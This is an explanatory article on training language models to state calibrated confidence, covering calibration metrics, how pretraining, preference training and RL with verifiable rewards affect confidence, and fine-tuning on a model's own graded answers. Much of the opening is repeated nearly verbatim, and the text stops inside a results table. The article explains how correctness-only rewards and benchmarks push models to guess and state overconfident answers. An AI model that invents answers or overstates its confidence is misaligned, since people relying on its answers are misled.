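# Training objectives that reward calibrated confidence in language models

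## Calibrated confidence and why ordinary training does not reward it

A large language model's wrong answers are written in the same fluent prose as its right ones, so people who act on those answers need some sign of which to trust. One such sign is a probability attached to the answer, such as "Canberra, 95 percent". The probability helps only if about 95 of every 100 answers the model gives at 95 percent are correct. A model with this property is calibrated. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to train models to be calibrated by fine-tuning them on records of their own right and wrong answers, scoring their stated probabilities with rules from weather forecasting, rewarding them for declining to answer, and training them to hedge in prose. These methods are needed because no ordinary stage of training rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately.

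Confidence is the probability a model gives that its answer is correct, and it can be measured in several ways. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question the probability of the letter B can serve as its confidence in B. For a longer answer, an analyst can combine the token probabilities, or ask the model the same question many times and measure its self-consistency, the share of answers that agree with the most frequent one. Stated confidence is what the model writes in its output about how likely its answer is to be correct, as a number or in words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, and that users and downstream software see only the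 text. That is a good reason to train stated confidence, though much of the evidence on what ordinary training does concerns token probabilities and self-consistency.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. In symbols, a model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

for every value *p* that it gives. This is a property of many answers taken together, and nobody can check the calibration of a single one. It is also separate from accuracy: a weak model that is right 20 percent of the time, and gives 20 percent as its confidence, is perfectly calibrated. Discrimination is something else again, namely how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

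### Three measures and a worked example

The usual measures need two inputs for each answer *i*: a confidence $c_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the *N* answers into *M* bins of similar confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence across the bins, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

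$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The result depends on where the analyst draws the bins, and papers rarely justify that choice. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a model that always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy. Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half:

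$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence in the correct answer and $c^{-}$ is the confidence in the incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose two models each answer 60 percent of a set of questions correctly. Model A assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 0.9 to half its answers and 0.3 to the rest, and exactly 90 percent and 30 percent of those answers are correct, respectively. Both models have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but B's scores are very useful for deciding which answers to check, while A's are no use because they are all the same.

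The other two measures differ between A and B. B gives a confidence of 0.9 to three quarters of its correct answers and one in eight of its wrong answers. A randomly chosen correct answer therefore has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.75 × 0.875, or 0.656, and the same confidence with probability 0.3125. Adding half the probability of a tie gives an AUROC of 0.81. An answer that a calibrated model gives at confidence *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the Brier score on average, so A scores 0.24 and B scores the mean of 0.09 and 0.21, which is 0.15.

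A third model, C, illustrates the opposite point. It behaves like B except that it writes 0.99 where B writes 0.9, and 0.89 where B writes 0.3.

| Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 0.6 | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.3 | 60% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.99 or 0.89 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

C is badly overconfident, but it has the same AUROC as B because it ranks answers in the same order, and AUROC depends only on ranking. B has the best Brier score of the three, though a Brier score alone doesn't distinguish poor calibration from poor discrimination. A is the most important case for judging training methods. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, predicting the dataset's overall accuracy for every answer can push ECE towards zero, so a method that lowers ECE may have taught a model only its average accuracy.

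### What each stage of training rewards

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss favours calibrated token probabilities. Suppose the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on some class of two-choice questions, but that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. The average loss is about 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673, and because pretraining adjusts the model to reduce its loss, it tends to move the probability towards 0.6.

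Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, made this argument precise for whole answers, grouping phrasings that mean the same thing. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over those groups exactly when no rule of the form "wherever confidence in the top answer is 70 percent, shift it by a fixed amount" would lower its loss. They conjecture, with partial proofs, that pretraining removes the errors such rules would correct. They expect this to hold where the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its own answers will be distributed.

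Pretraining produces a base model, and all training after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but applies it to chosen examples of prompts with good responses. Preference training uses comparisons in which people, or another model, pick the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those choices and then train the language model to score highly on it; direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods depend on which response the judges preferred, and reward models can favour answers that merely sound confident.

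Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the usual way to train reasoning in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer *y*, and the checker compares *y* with the reference answer *y*\*. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give the standard reward, which is correctness and nothing else:

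$$R(y, y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches } y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt it samples a group of responses and turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, using the group's mean reward *m* and standard deviation *σ*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

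If a model has a 5 percent chance of guessing the answer to a question, a guess has an expected reward of 0.05 and "I don't know" has a reward of zero. Guessing is therefore better, and would be even at one chance in a thousand. The same is true under GRPO. Eight guesses at 5 percent include at least one correct answer about a third of the time. In a group of eight responses with one correct answer, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct response has an advantage of about +2.65. The other seven each have about −0.38, whether they admitted ignorance or invented an answer. If all eight fail to answer correctly, their rewards are equal and the group gives no training signal. Declining to answer therefore never has a higher advantage than another response in the same group.

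Most current benchmarks also reward guessing, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that signals its uncertainty correctly with an otherwise identical model that always guesses when unsure. Under this grading, the model that guesses scores higher. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses.

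A reward based only on correctness ignores any confidence the model states. If two responses give the same correct answer, one with 95 percent confidence and the other with 40 percent, both earn 1. If the answer is wrong, both earn 0. Training may still change the stated confidence, because it makes the tokens that express it more or less likely along with the rest of the response, but nothing moves it towards the true probability that the answer is correct. The obvious fix is to include the stated confidence in the reward through a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

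### What happens to confidence in practice

The best-known evidence that post-training can reduce calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It compared the model before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, using the token probabilities of the letters A to D. The base model was "highly calibrated" and the post-trained model was much less so. This comparison covered only one model and one multiple-choice test, and OpenAI disclosed too little about the training to show which part of it reduced calibration.

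Nakkiran and colleagues have since tested calibration much more broadly, running more than 650 evaluations on open question answering with models from about half a billion to 70 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses to each question and used the share that gave the most frequent answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the instruction-tuned versions were not, and these were usually overconfident. For Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This comparison links miscalibration to the preference step far more directly than the GPT-4 plot does.

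However, base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering, in this case by becoming underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most frequent answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Reasoning models are designed to work step by step, so developers cannot count on light post-training alone to preserve the base model's good calibration.

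In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence during RLVR of the open model Qwen3-8B, using plain GRPO on mathematics problems. They tested the model on AIME24, the 2024 papers of an American school mathematics competition. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy on the same problems also rose, from 27.5 to 42.5 percent, but remained far below confidence.

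The 0.98 very probably comes from token probabilities rather than stated confidence. Ma and colleagues trained this model without instructing it to write a number, and the overconfidence figures they give with the 0.98 match their token-probability results. They define token-based confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, but over hundreds of tokens that product would be close to zero, so they presumably plotted some per-token average. If so, the rise shows that the model's text became nearly deterministic, which is less specific than an estimate that it is right 98 times in 100. Their overconfidence score, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. I would put more weight on the direction of that change than on its size, because the trained model's score exceeds its ECE (0.362 against 0.248), which is impossible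 under the printed formula.

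## Calibrated confidence and why ordinary training does not reward it

A large language model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so people who act on its answers need some other sign of which to trust. The model can give a probability with each answer, such as "Canberra, 95 percent", but this helps only if about 95 percent of the answers it gives with that probability are correct. A model whose stated probabilities match its accuracy in this way is calibrated, and since about 2022 researchers have tried to train models to be calibrated. They have fine-tuned models on records of the models' own right and wrong answers, scored stated probabilities with rules that come from weather forecasting, rewarded models for declining to answer, and trained them to hedge in prose. Researchers have to add this training because no ordinary stage of training rewards a model for stating its confidence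 accurately.

Confidence is the probability a model gives that its answer is correct, and it can be measured in several ways. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question the probability of the letter B is its confidence in B. For a longer answer, an analyst can combine the token probabilities, or ask the model the same question many times and measure its self-consistency, which is the share of answers that agree with the most frequent one. Stated confidence is what the model writes in its output, as a number or in words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, and that users and downstream software see only the text. That is a good reason to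 train stated confidence, though much of the evidence on the effects of ordinary training concerns token probabilities and self-consistency.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. In symbols, a model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

for every value *p* that it gives. This is a property of many answers taken together, and nobody can check the calibration of a single one. It is also separate from accuracy: a weak model that is right 20 percent of the time, and gives 20 percent as its confidence, is perfectly calibrated. Discrimination is something else again, namely how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

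### Three measures and a worked example

The usual measures need two inputs for each answer *i*: a confidence $c_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the *N* answers into *M* bins of similar confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence across the bins, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

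$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The result depends on where the analyst draws the bins, a choice that papers rarely justify, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

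Lower is better, and a model that always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy. Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence in the correct answer and $c^{-}$ is the confidence in the incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

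Suppose two models each answer 60 percent of a set of questions correctly. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Model B assigns 0.9 to half of its answers and 0.3 to the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Both have an ECE of zero, but only Model B's confidence helps someone decide which answers to check.

The difference between A and B shows in AUROC and the Brier score. B gives a confidence of 0.9 to three quarters of its correct answers and one eighth of its wrong ones. A random correct answer therefore has higher confidence than a random wrong one with probability 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.656, and equal confidence with probability 0.3125. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.81. When a calibrated model answers with confidence *p*, its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*). The Brier score is therefore 0.24 for A and 0.15 for B, the mean of 0.09 and 0.21.

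Another model, C, behaves like B except that it writes 0.99 where B writes 0.9, and 0.89 where B writes 0.3.

| Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 0.6 | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.9 or 0.3 | 60% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.99 or 0.89 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

C is badly overconfident, but it has the same AUROC as B because it ranks answers the same way and AUROC depends only on ranking. B has the best Brier score of the three, but a Brier score alone can't distinguish poor calibration from poor discrimination. A matters most for judging training methods. A model can bring its ECE near zero by always giving its overall accuracy on the dataset as its confidence, so a method that lowers ECE may have taught the model only its average accuracy.

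### What each stage of training rewards

Developers pretrain a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss favours calibrated token probabilities. If the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on a class of two-choice questions, but that answer is right only 60 percent of the time, the average loss is about 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673, so pretraining pushes the model toward the lower probability.

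Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, made this argument precise for whole answers, grouping phrasings with the same meaning. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over those groups exactly when no rule of the form "wherever confidence in the top answer is 70 percent, shift it by a fixed amount" would lower its loss. They also conjecture, with partial proofs, that pretraining removes the errors such a rule could correct. They expect this to hold where the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token.

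Pretraining produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but on chosen examples of prompts with good responses. Preference training uses comparisons in which people or another model pick the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those choices and then train the language model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both methods train the model towards the responses that judges preferred, and reward models can favour answers that merely sound confident.

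Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the usual way to train reasoning in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer *y*, and the checker compares *y* with the reference answer *y*\*. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give the standard reward, which is correctness and nothing else:

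$$R(y, y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches } y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt it samples a group of responses and turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, using the group's mean reward *m* and standard deviation *σ*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

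If a model has a 5 percent chance of guessing the answer to a question, a guess has an expected reward of 0.05 and "I don't know" has an expected reward of zero. Guessing is therefore better, and it would still be better at one chance in a thousand. GRPO also favors guessing. At 5 percent, a group of eight guesses contains at least one correct answer about a third of the time. When exactly one of eight responses is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct response has an advantage of about +2.65. The other seven have about −0.38 each, whether they admitted ignorance or invented an answer. If all eight miss, the rewards are equal and the group gives no training signal, so declining never scores higher than another response in any group.

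Most current benchmarks also reward guessing, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that signals its uncertainty correctly with an otherwise identical model that always guesses when unsure. The guessing model scores higher under this grading. Developers who choose between versions of a model by such scores will tend to keep the one that guesses.

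A reward based only on correctness ignores stated confidence. If two responses give the same answer, one with 95 percent confidence and the other with 40 percent, both earn 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training may still change the stated number, since the tokens that express it are made more or less likely along with the rest of the response, but nothing moves it towards the true probability that the answer is correct. The obvious fix is to include the number in the reward through a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals that probability.

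### What happens to confidence in practice

The best-known observation comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which used part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to compare the model's calibration before and after post-training. Confidence was measured by the token probabilities of the letters A to D. The base model was "highly calibrated" and the post-trained model was much less so. The comparison covered only one model and one test, and OpenAI disclosed too little about the training for anyone to say which part of it reduced calibration.

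Nakkiran and colleagues have since provided much broader evidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on open question answering, using models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses to each question and took the share of the most frequent answer as the confidence. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including the smallest. Many of the instruction-tuned versions were miscalibrated, typically by being overconfident. The most useful comparison is between versions of Mistral-7B from different training stages. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This points to the preference step as the cause far more directly than the GPT-4 plot does.

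Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering, but they became underconfident rather than overconfident. On grade-school problems, the most frequent answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Since reasoning models work step by step by design, a developer cannot count on preserving the base model's good calibration just by limiting post-training.

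In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked the confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, during RLVR with plain GRPO. They trained the model on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME24, the 2024 papers of an American school mathematics competition. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy on the same problems also rose, from 27.5 to 42.5 percent, but remained far below confidence.

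The 0.98 very probably comes from token probabilities rather than stated confidence. Ma and colleagues trained this model without instructing it to write a number, and the overconfidence figures they quote alongside the 0.98 match their results for token probabilities. They define token-based confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, but over hundreds of tokens that product would be close to zero, so they presumably plotted some per-token average. If so, the rise shows that the model's text became nearly deterministic, which is not the same as a stated 98% chance of being correct. Their overconfidence score, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average over five mathematics benchmarks. The direction of that change deserves more weight than its size, because by the printed formula the score can never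 exceed ECE, yet for the trained model it does (0.362 against 0.248).

The narrowing can happen because the expected reward is the total probability on correct responses, which reaches its maximum when all the probability is on one correct response. Ma and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is built into the method, which slightly overstates the result. The proof in their own appendix shows that any mixture of correct responses scores equally well, so the reward permits the narrowing but doesn't require it.

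A reward for correctness also cannot easily undo existing overconfidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that, in responses sampled before any such training, the token probabilities on the final decision were already close to 1. GRPO can only make some of the sampled responses more probable, and none of them were calibrated. In the same experiments, supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy less than GRPO but produced much better calibration.

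The results are different for stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the correctness-only reward on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and asked for a confidence only at test time. Accuracy rose from 39.7 to 63.0 percent and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but AUROC also fell, from 0.54 to 0.50. A model that wrote "100 percent" under every answer would get the same scores at that accuracy, with ECE and Brier score both at 0.37. Ma and colleagues report the same pattern for stated confidence across their five benchmarks, with accuracy rising from 46.4 to 57.4 percent, ECE falling from 0.435 to 0.372, and AUROC falling from 0.609 to 0.532. In both cases ECE improved because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already high, while the confidence lost most or all of the little information it had carried about which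 answers were correct.

The common summary that post-training destroys calibration therefore fits token probabilities and self-consistency better than stated confidence, which in these two experiments was already poor before post-training. Earlier work reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models, though still prone to overconfidence. The leading commercial systems are hard to compare. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

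### What a trainer has to choose

Improving on ordinary training first requires choosing which form of confidence to train. A number is easy to score, and software can act on it. Hedged wording is closer to what people read in a long answer, but someone has to decide what probability "I think" stands for. Declining to answer is the crudest form because it allows only two levels of confidence.

The choice of confidence label is less obvious. Suppose a model gets a question right in six of eight attempts. A trainer can label each attempt by its own result, 1 or 0, or label all eight 0.75. The individual results are noisy, but a model can learn from them to tell a sound attempt from a bad one. The shared label is less noisy, but it describes the question more than the answer, so even the two wrong attempts get 0.75. Ma and colleagues combine the two labels in a method that rewards the answer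 and the confidence separately.

The reward also has to depend on the model's stated confidence. The trainer has to decide how much weight to give that confidence relative to correctness, and whether "I don't know" should earn a reward between those for a right answer and a wrong one. A careless choice can reward a deliberately wrong answer at near-zero confidence more than an honest attempt.

The tests need the same care, because ECE improved so much in the HotpotQA experiment even though the model's confidence was not useful. At a minimum, a trainer needs to measure AUROC or the Brier score alongside ECE, compare accuracy before and after training, and include some questions of a kind not found in the training data.

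## Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own record of correct answers

The simplest way to train stated confidence is to show a model how often it has been right. A trainer collects the model's answers to questions with known solutions, sorts them into groups, works out how often the answers in each group are correct, and fine-tunes the model to write that rate next to its answer. This takes no reward function, and a trainer can do it through a commercial fine-tuning service without access to the model's weights. The hard part is choosing how to group the answers, because that choice limits what the model can learn about its own mistakes.

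### From sampled answers to confidence labels

The trainer first samples the model's answers to a few thousand questions. Some trainers take one answer per question by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Others draw ten or thirty answers per question at a temperature of 1, so that the model picks each token with the probability it computed.

Trainers then grade the answers. Software can check a multiple-choice letter or an integer against the reference answer. For free text, trainers usually have a second language model judge whether the answer means the same thing as the reference, and the second model's mistakes end up in the labels.

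The grades then have to become confidence targets, and the right method depends on where the confidence will appear. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 20 of 30 attempts. If the confidence is a probability that the model computes internally, the trainer can use the grades as they are, with 20 copies of the question labelled "correct" and 10 labelled "incorrect". For a predicted probability *p*, the average cross-entropy loss is

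$$L(p) = -\tfrac{2}{3}\log p - \tfrac{1}{3}\log(1 - p)$$

which is lowest at *p* = 2/3. Right-or-wrong labels therefore pull the probability towards the success rate, even though nobody has calculated that rate.

Suppose the model instead writes its confidence as a number, and it answers a question correctly two thirds of the time. If the training text has "100%" after correct answers and "0%" after incorrect ones, the model learns to write "100%" for that question with probability two thirds, and under greedy decoding it will write "100%" every time. To get "67%" in the output, the trainer has to average the grades beforehand and put "67%" in the training text. Even then, the loss is the same whether the model puts its remaining probability on "66%" or on "5%".

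Finally, the trainer fine-tunes the model on text that contains the question, an answer and the confidence target. The answer has to be the model's own, even when it is wrong. If the trainer substituted the reference answer, the text would pair a confidence target of, for example, 20 percent with an answer that is always correct.

### Labels by question type, by question and by answer

Researchers developed the main kinds of label between 2022 and 2024, on models now far behind the frontier. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, averaged accuracy over the widest groups of problems. They gave GPT-3 addition and subtraction problems from about a hundred sub-tasks, which differed in operation, number of digits and number format. They took 100 problems from each sub-task and labeled every answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task. If GPT-3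 solved 19 of the 100, all 100 training examples had a confidence of 19 percent, including the 19 correct ones.

Lin and colleagues acknowledged a drawback of labelling each answer with GPT-3's average accuracy on its sub-task. Such a label could give "10 × 10 = 100" a low confidence just because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplication. A model that fitted the labels perfectly would give the same confidence to every answer within a sub-task, so its AUROC there would be 0.5.

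The coarse labels also made it hard to know when to stop training. On a sub-task with 50 percent accuracy, a model that gave 100 percent confidence to its correct answers and 0 to its wrong ones would have a perfect Brier score, but training would push both numbers towards 50. In Lin and colleagues' run, the loss against the labels kept falling while the Brier score on individual answers levelled off or got worse, so they stopped after about 2,700 of roughly 10,000 examples. The model's stated confidence was much better calibrated on the kinds of problem it had trained on than on new ones. In a variant with five verbal levels, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" did very slightly better than ordered words from "lowest" to "highest", so GPT-3 apparently learned the scale from the examples, with little help from the words' ordinary meanings.

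In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured the success rate for each question separately. They drew 30 answers to each question and used the duplicated right-or-wrong labels described above. An extra output attached to Anthropic's models gave the confidence as a probability at the last token of the question, before the model had produced any answer. The team also tried training the model to write a percentage, but saw no major gain in early experiments. Because the individual labels were noisy, they needed an unusually large batch size of 7,680 examples.

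Their 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151 on held-out short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA. When they trained it on trivia, arithmetic, missing-word and programming questions together, its AUROC on those four tasks ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. These figures measure how well the model separates questions it usually gets right from questions it usually gets wrong, so they are not comparable with an AUROC over individual answers.

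Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example that shows the drawback of giving every answer to a question the same label. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks at random, it will be right about three quarters of the time. A question-level label then assigns the same 75 percent to 51, which is composite (3 × 17), and to 53, which is prime.

Labels for individual answers avoid this. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, took one greedy answer per question, graded it right or wrong, and collected about 20,000 such examples from sixteen benchmark datasets. They then compared three ways of training six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, to predict the grade:

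- A probe is a small neural network that reads the language model's final-layer features and outputs a probability, while the language model itself stays frozen.
- Adapter training uses the same small network but also adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), a modest number of extra weights that let training change the features.
- Adapter training with a prompt drops the small network. It asks the model in words whether the proposed answer is correct, and takes the probability of the token for "yes" as the confidence.

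Kapoor and colleagues tested all three on MMLU. With the usual multiple-choice options, even the probe beat the untrained methods. When the options were removed and the models had to write an answer, good results required changing the features, and the adapter with a prompt did clearly better than the probe. Training also needed a penalty that kept the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original model's. Without the penalty, mean ECE rose from 10.8 to 29.9 percent, while AUROC hardly changed (from 71.6 to 70.2 percent).

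Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the simpler baselines, and additional answers helped less after about 5,000. MMLU covers social science, which was almost absent from the training mixture, so these comparisons already include some transfer to new subjects.

In one experiment, they kept the grades but replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect options, so that only the question could help predict the grade. The resulting model did about as well as the probe, but much worse than one trained on the real answers. A good part of what these models learned from the grades was therefore which questions are hard, but they also learned something about whether a particular answer is right.

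In all of these experiments, the model learned to give a number or a level of confidence without explaining it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) added explanations in *SaySelf*. They sampled several chains of reasoning for each question, summarised the inconsistencies between them, and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it wrote a rationale for its uncertainty along with its confidence. They then used reinforcement learning to reward confident correct answers and penalise confident wrong ones. A reward can penalise a wrong answer given with 95 percent confidence more heavily than one given with 60 percent, which the token-by-token loss of supervised fine-tuning cannot do. According to the abstract, *SaySelf* reduced calibration error while maintaining task performance, and the rationales further improved calibration.

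### Why the record must be the model's own, and recent

Confidence labels should come from the model's own record, because people and other models fail on different questions. Lin and colleagues note that GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz and much worse on multiplication problems such as 2 × 3 × 7. Labels based on human ability would have made it underconfident about security and overconfident about arithmetic.

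For the same reason, a record goes out of date when the model improves. In the run by Ma and colleagues described earlier, labels made from the model's answers before reinforcement learning would have been about 15 points too low on average by the end of training. Kapoor and colleagues expected these changing labels to be a serious obstacle to training answers and confidence together.

A trainer can deal with this by regenerating the labels. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) describes a method called ConfSFT, which does this in rounds. In each round, the current model reasons through a fresh set of problems, the trainer builds new confidence labels for points partway through that reasoning, and the model trains on them. The loss covers only the confidence label, so the training does not directly make any answer more likely.

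Kadavath and colleagues tested how much a model's record of correct answers is specific to that model, using two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average confidence was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model was more confident on the questions that it alone answered correctly, but only by about 0.06.

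They then trained each model on the other's record. Model B predicted its own record better than model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two predicted A's record equally well, at 0.863. Kapoor and colleagues even found that a trained Mistral 7B predicted which of Llama 2 7B's answers were correct better than Llama 2 7B itself did.

So the grades have to come from the model whose confidence is being predicted, but a different model can make the predictions, which is useful if a separate checker is acceptable. The results also suggest that outdated grades would probably keep much of their value for ranking answers, because models largely agree on which questions are hard, but that the confidence levels would drift away from the model's real accuracy.

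### A worked case with ten samples per question

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence as a number between 0 and 1, using a label that combines repeated sampling with averaging over a group. They took the training questions from MMLU-Pro (expert-level questions with up to ten options), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA.

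For each question, they sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and computed the self-consistency *s*. For trivia, GPT-4.1 grouped different phrasings of the same answer, and GPT-4o graded the results. In an earlier check on 336 trivia questions, GPT-4o's grades matched human grades 97 percent of the time.

Self-consistency alone is a poor target, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. Steyvers and colleagues therefore looked up *a*(*s*), the share of correct answers among all questions in the dataset with the same self-consistency, and used that as the target with a little random noise:

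$$\hat{c} = a(s) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \text{ uniform between } -0.05 \text{ and } 0.05$$

In their example, a question on which eight of ten answers agree might get a target of only about 0.35. The training text for each question contained the most frequent answer followed by this number. They trained on 2,000 questions each from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, and 800 from TriviaQA. The sampling takes a lot of compute, but only during training. Afterwards the model states its confidence in a single response.

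The table gives results on new questions from the dataset each model trained on. Its last column shows how well the ten-sample self-consistency score itself separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after | AUROC of self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MMLU-Pro | 0.30 → 0.33 | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.71 |
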